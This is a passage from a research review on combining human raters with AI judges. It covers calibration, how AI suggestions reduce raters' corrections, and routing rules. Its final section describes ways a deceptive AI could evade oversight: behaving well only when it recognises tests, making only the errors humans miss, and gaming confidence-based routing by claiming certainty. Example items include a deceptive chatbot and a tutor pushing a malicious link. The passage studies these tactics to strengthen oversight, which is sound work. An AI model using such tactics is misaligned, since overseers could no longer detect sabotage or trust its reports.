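|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 60.5% | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 37.7% | 49.9% | 35.2% |

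In both studies, the AI was less accurate on items where its confidence was low. In the fact-checking study, humans were only slightly less accurate than usual on these items and did better than the AI. In the broader study, humans also struggled with them, so sending them all to humans would not have improved accuracy.

Confidence was least useful when the task was to detect deception. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or recalibrating GPT-5-mini's confidence, and on their three deception tasks, every one had an AUC of about 0.5. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In one of these tasks, SHADE-Arena, the model reads transcripts and decides whether an agent is secretly pursuing a harmful goal while doing routine work. It judged 59% of the transcripts correctly and was highly confident throughout.

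Some of those errors may have been correct judgments. The researchers counted a SHADE-Arena transcript as deceptive only if the agent succeeded in its secret task, so a judge would have been marked wrong for flagging a failed attempt. Shi and colleagues found a transcript where this seems to have happened. No confidence measure can predict mistakes in the labels, so the true AUC may be somewhat better than 0.5.

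### When help removes corrections

Shi and colleagues also tested helping raters by having Sonnet offer them up to three possible answers, each with a short argument. The answers were in random order so that raters couldn't tell which was Sonnet's top answer. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items that Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong.

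This is a large loss for a company that uses raters to catch the AI's errors. The opportunity fell from 12.7% of items to about 7.1%, which lowered the accuracy of a perfect router from 78.0% to about 72.4%. A company that looked only at the raters' overall accuracy would have seen almost no harm.

In one item from a deception task, a user asked a chatbot how common eating disorders were in their demographic group compared with others. The chatbot replied that the user was statistically less likely to have one, which assumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the chatbot said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct answer, but also a plausible argument that the second reply was truthful, and two of the three raters who saw the suggestions agreed with that argument.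 Across the task, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, raters who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time.

Shi and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and did not assign raters at random, so some of the fall could reflect differences between the groups. But raters who got a different form of help, from Gemini, showed a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8% on Gemini's errors. Jain and colleagues' raters also did worse on the AI's errors when they saw its verdicts and reasoning.

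The second form of help divided each question into smaller ones, which can miss what the rater is supposed to judge. Xu and colleagues used a version of this method on a conversation in which an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke the task into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the conversation, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method produced the wrong final answer for all 17 deception items in the test.

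### Private information or different mistakes

A human who corrects an AI may have information the AI lacks, or may have made fewer mistakes with the same information. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) treats differences in information as a separate reason humans and machines can complement each other. In its simulations, as the human and the machine shared more information, combining their judgments on the same case helped less, and assigning each case to one of them helped more. Assigning cases this way therefore suits raters who read the same text as the AI, provided someone can tell which of them should decide each case.

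The fact-checkers and the AI could both search the web, but the fact-checkers had some private information when they found pages the AI had missed. Xu and colleagues also let their raters search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on those tools alone. On one fact-finding task, these raters corrected the AI on 12 items, all of which they could have answered with a simple search. Shi and colleagues don't know how many of their raters searched the web.

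Other corrections probably fixed different kinds of mistakes. One of Shi and colleagues' tasks asked which of several statements about a culture were true, and 1,141 of its 1,227 questions had exactly one true statement. In cases where only the raters or only Sonnet answered correctly, the raters were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times if Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true. If Sonnet had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and the raters 20 times. A developer could probably remove much of the raters' advantage by telling Sonnet that these questions usually have only one true statement.

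The household robot task supports the same conclusion. On one group of instructions, Sonnet would have accepted 48 unsafe tasks that the raters refused, and 15 safe ones that they wrongly refused. Their vetoes of Sonnet would therefore have been right 76% of the time. Most of the useful vetoes did not depend on experience of real kitchens or anything else that only a human could know, because switching to Gemini, which had no more information than Sonnet, removed more than half of the 48. Against Gemini, the raters' vetoes would have been right in only 20 of 34 cases.

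A company can test whether a rater knows something the AI doesn't by giving the AI whatever the rater noticed and asking it again. If a new fact changes the AI's answer, the company should find a way to supply such facts routinely. If the AI changes its answer after just rereading the text, or if another model gets it right, the company may be able to fix the error without a human. Even then, raters can be worth keeping. On seven of the eight tasks, they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was more accurate than they were.

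Sometimes neither the rater nor the AI has the relevant information. One task asked which of two replies a user had preferred. In one item, the reply the user chose ended with a question about a film they had watched. Sonnet and Gemini both chose the other reply, and Sonnet's explanation called the question out of place. The user had presumably mentioned the film earlier, but the researchers had left out that part of the conversation. The three unaided raters chose the right reply, though all were only moderately confident. The missing messages would probably have settled the choice, which more careful reading could not have done.

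Patterns in past mistakes are also an unreliable basis for deciding whether a human or the AI should answer. Xu and colleagues found that humans were better at noticing social manipulation and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. Shi and colleagues turned this and similar findings into written instructions for a language model, which then decided who should answer each new item. On average, its choices were about one point less accurate than always using the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The patterns came from other tasks and a different model, and they did not hold for the new items.

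### Judging an AI that may deceive

Using a reliability weight means assuming that an AI will keep making the kinds of errors it made in the past. That assumption is reasonable for a model that misreads a difficult passage, but not for one that deliberately misleads its overseers. Even in the deception tasks, the AI judge was assessing another model's conduct, and nothing suggests that it was deceptive itself, so the studies don't show how well people would do against a judge that was trying to mislead them.

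A deceptive AI could have a good record because it behaves well during tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, warns that a model that can recognise them may change its behaviour and invalidate the results. Suppose an AI would sabotage 1% of its real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them. In 1,000 tests, its overseers would expect to see one act of sabotage instead of ten. If it recognised every test, they would see none, however many tests they ran.

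Models have some ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six openly available models it examined represented test prompts differently from ordinary ones. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. But recognising a test need not change what a model does. The same paper cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested.

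A small chance of deception matters most when an AI's record is excellent. Suppose an AI judge approves nearly all safe actions and mistakenly approves 0.1% of dangerous ones. It is then about 1,000 times as likely to approve a safe action as a dangerous one. Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the judge is deceptive and would approve any dangerous action. The chance that it approves a dangerous action rises to about 1.1%, and the ratio falls to about 90. As long as that 1% chance of deception remained, making fewer mistakes could never raise the ratio much above 100. If the judge instead mistakenly approved 20% of dangerous actions, the same chance of deception would lower the ratio only from 5 to 4.8.

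The human's record may not predict how well they would catch deliberate errors either. Unaided raters gave the right answer on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, but Sonnet had not chosen those errors to get past them. An AI that could predict which errors people notice could make only the ones they miss. If a router uses the AI's confidence to decide which items people check, the AI could also avoid those checks by claiming to be certain.

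A fixed rule that sends a random sample of cases to humans is harder to evade than one that sends only low-confidence cases, because the AI's stated confidence doesn't affect which cases are chosen. Suppose an agent commits 100 harmful acts and reports high confidence every time. The confidence-based rule would send none of them to a human. If people checked a random 5% of all cases and noticed 37% of the harmful acts they saw, they would have about an 85% chance of catching at least one. If the agent hid its actions well enough that people noticed only 5% of the harmful acts they saw, the chance would fall to about 22%.

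Private information could raise that last figure considerably. An agent can write a report that agrees with everything in the conversation, but it can't easily make the report agree with a bank statement or server log it has never seen. An overseer who has such a document can check the report against it. If the two conflict, the agent's good performance on ordinary tasks is a poor reason to defer to the agent.
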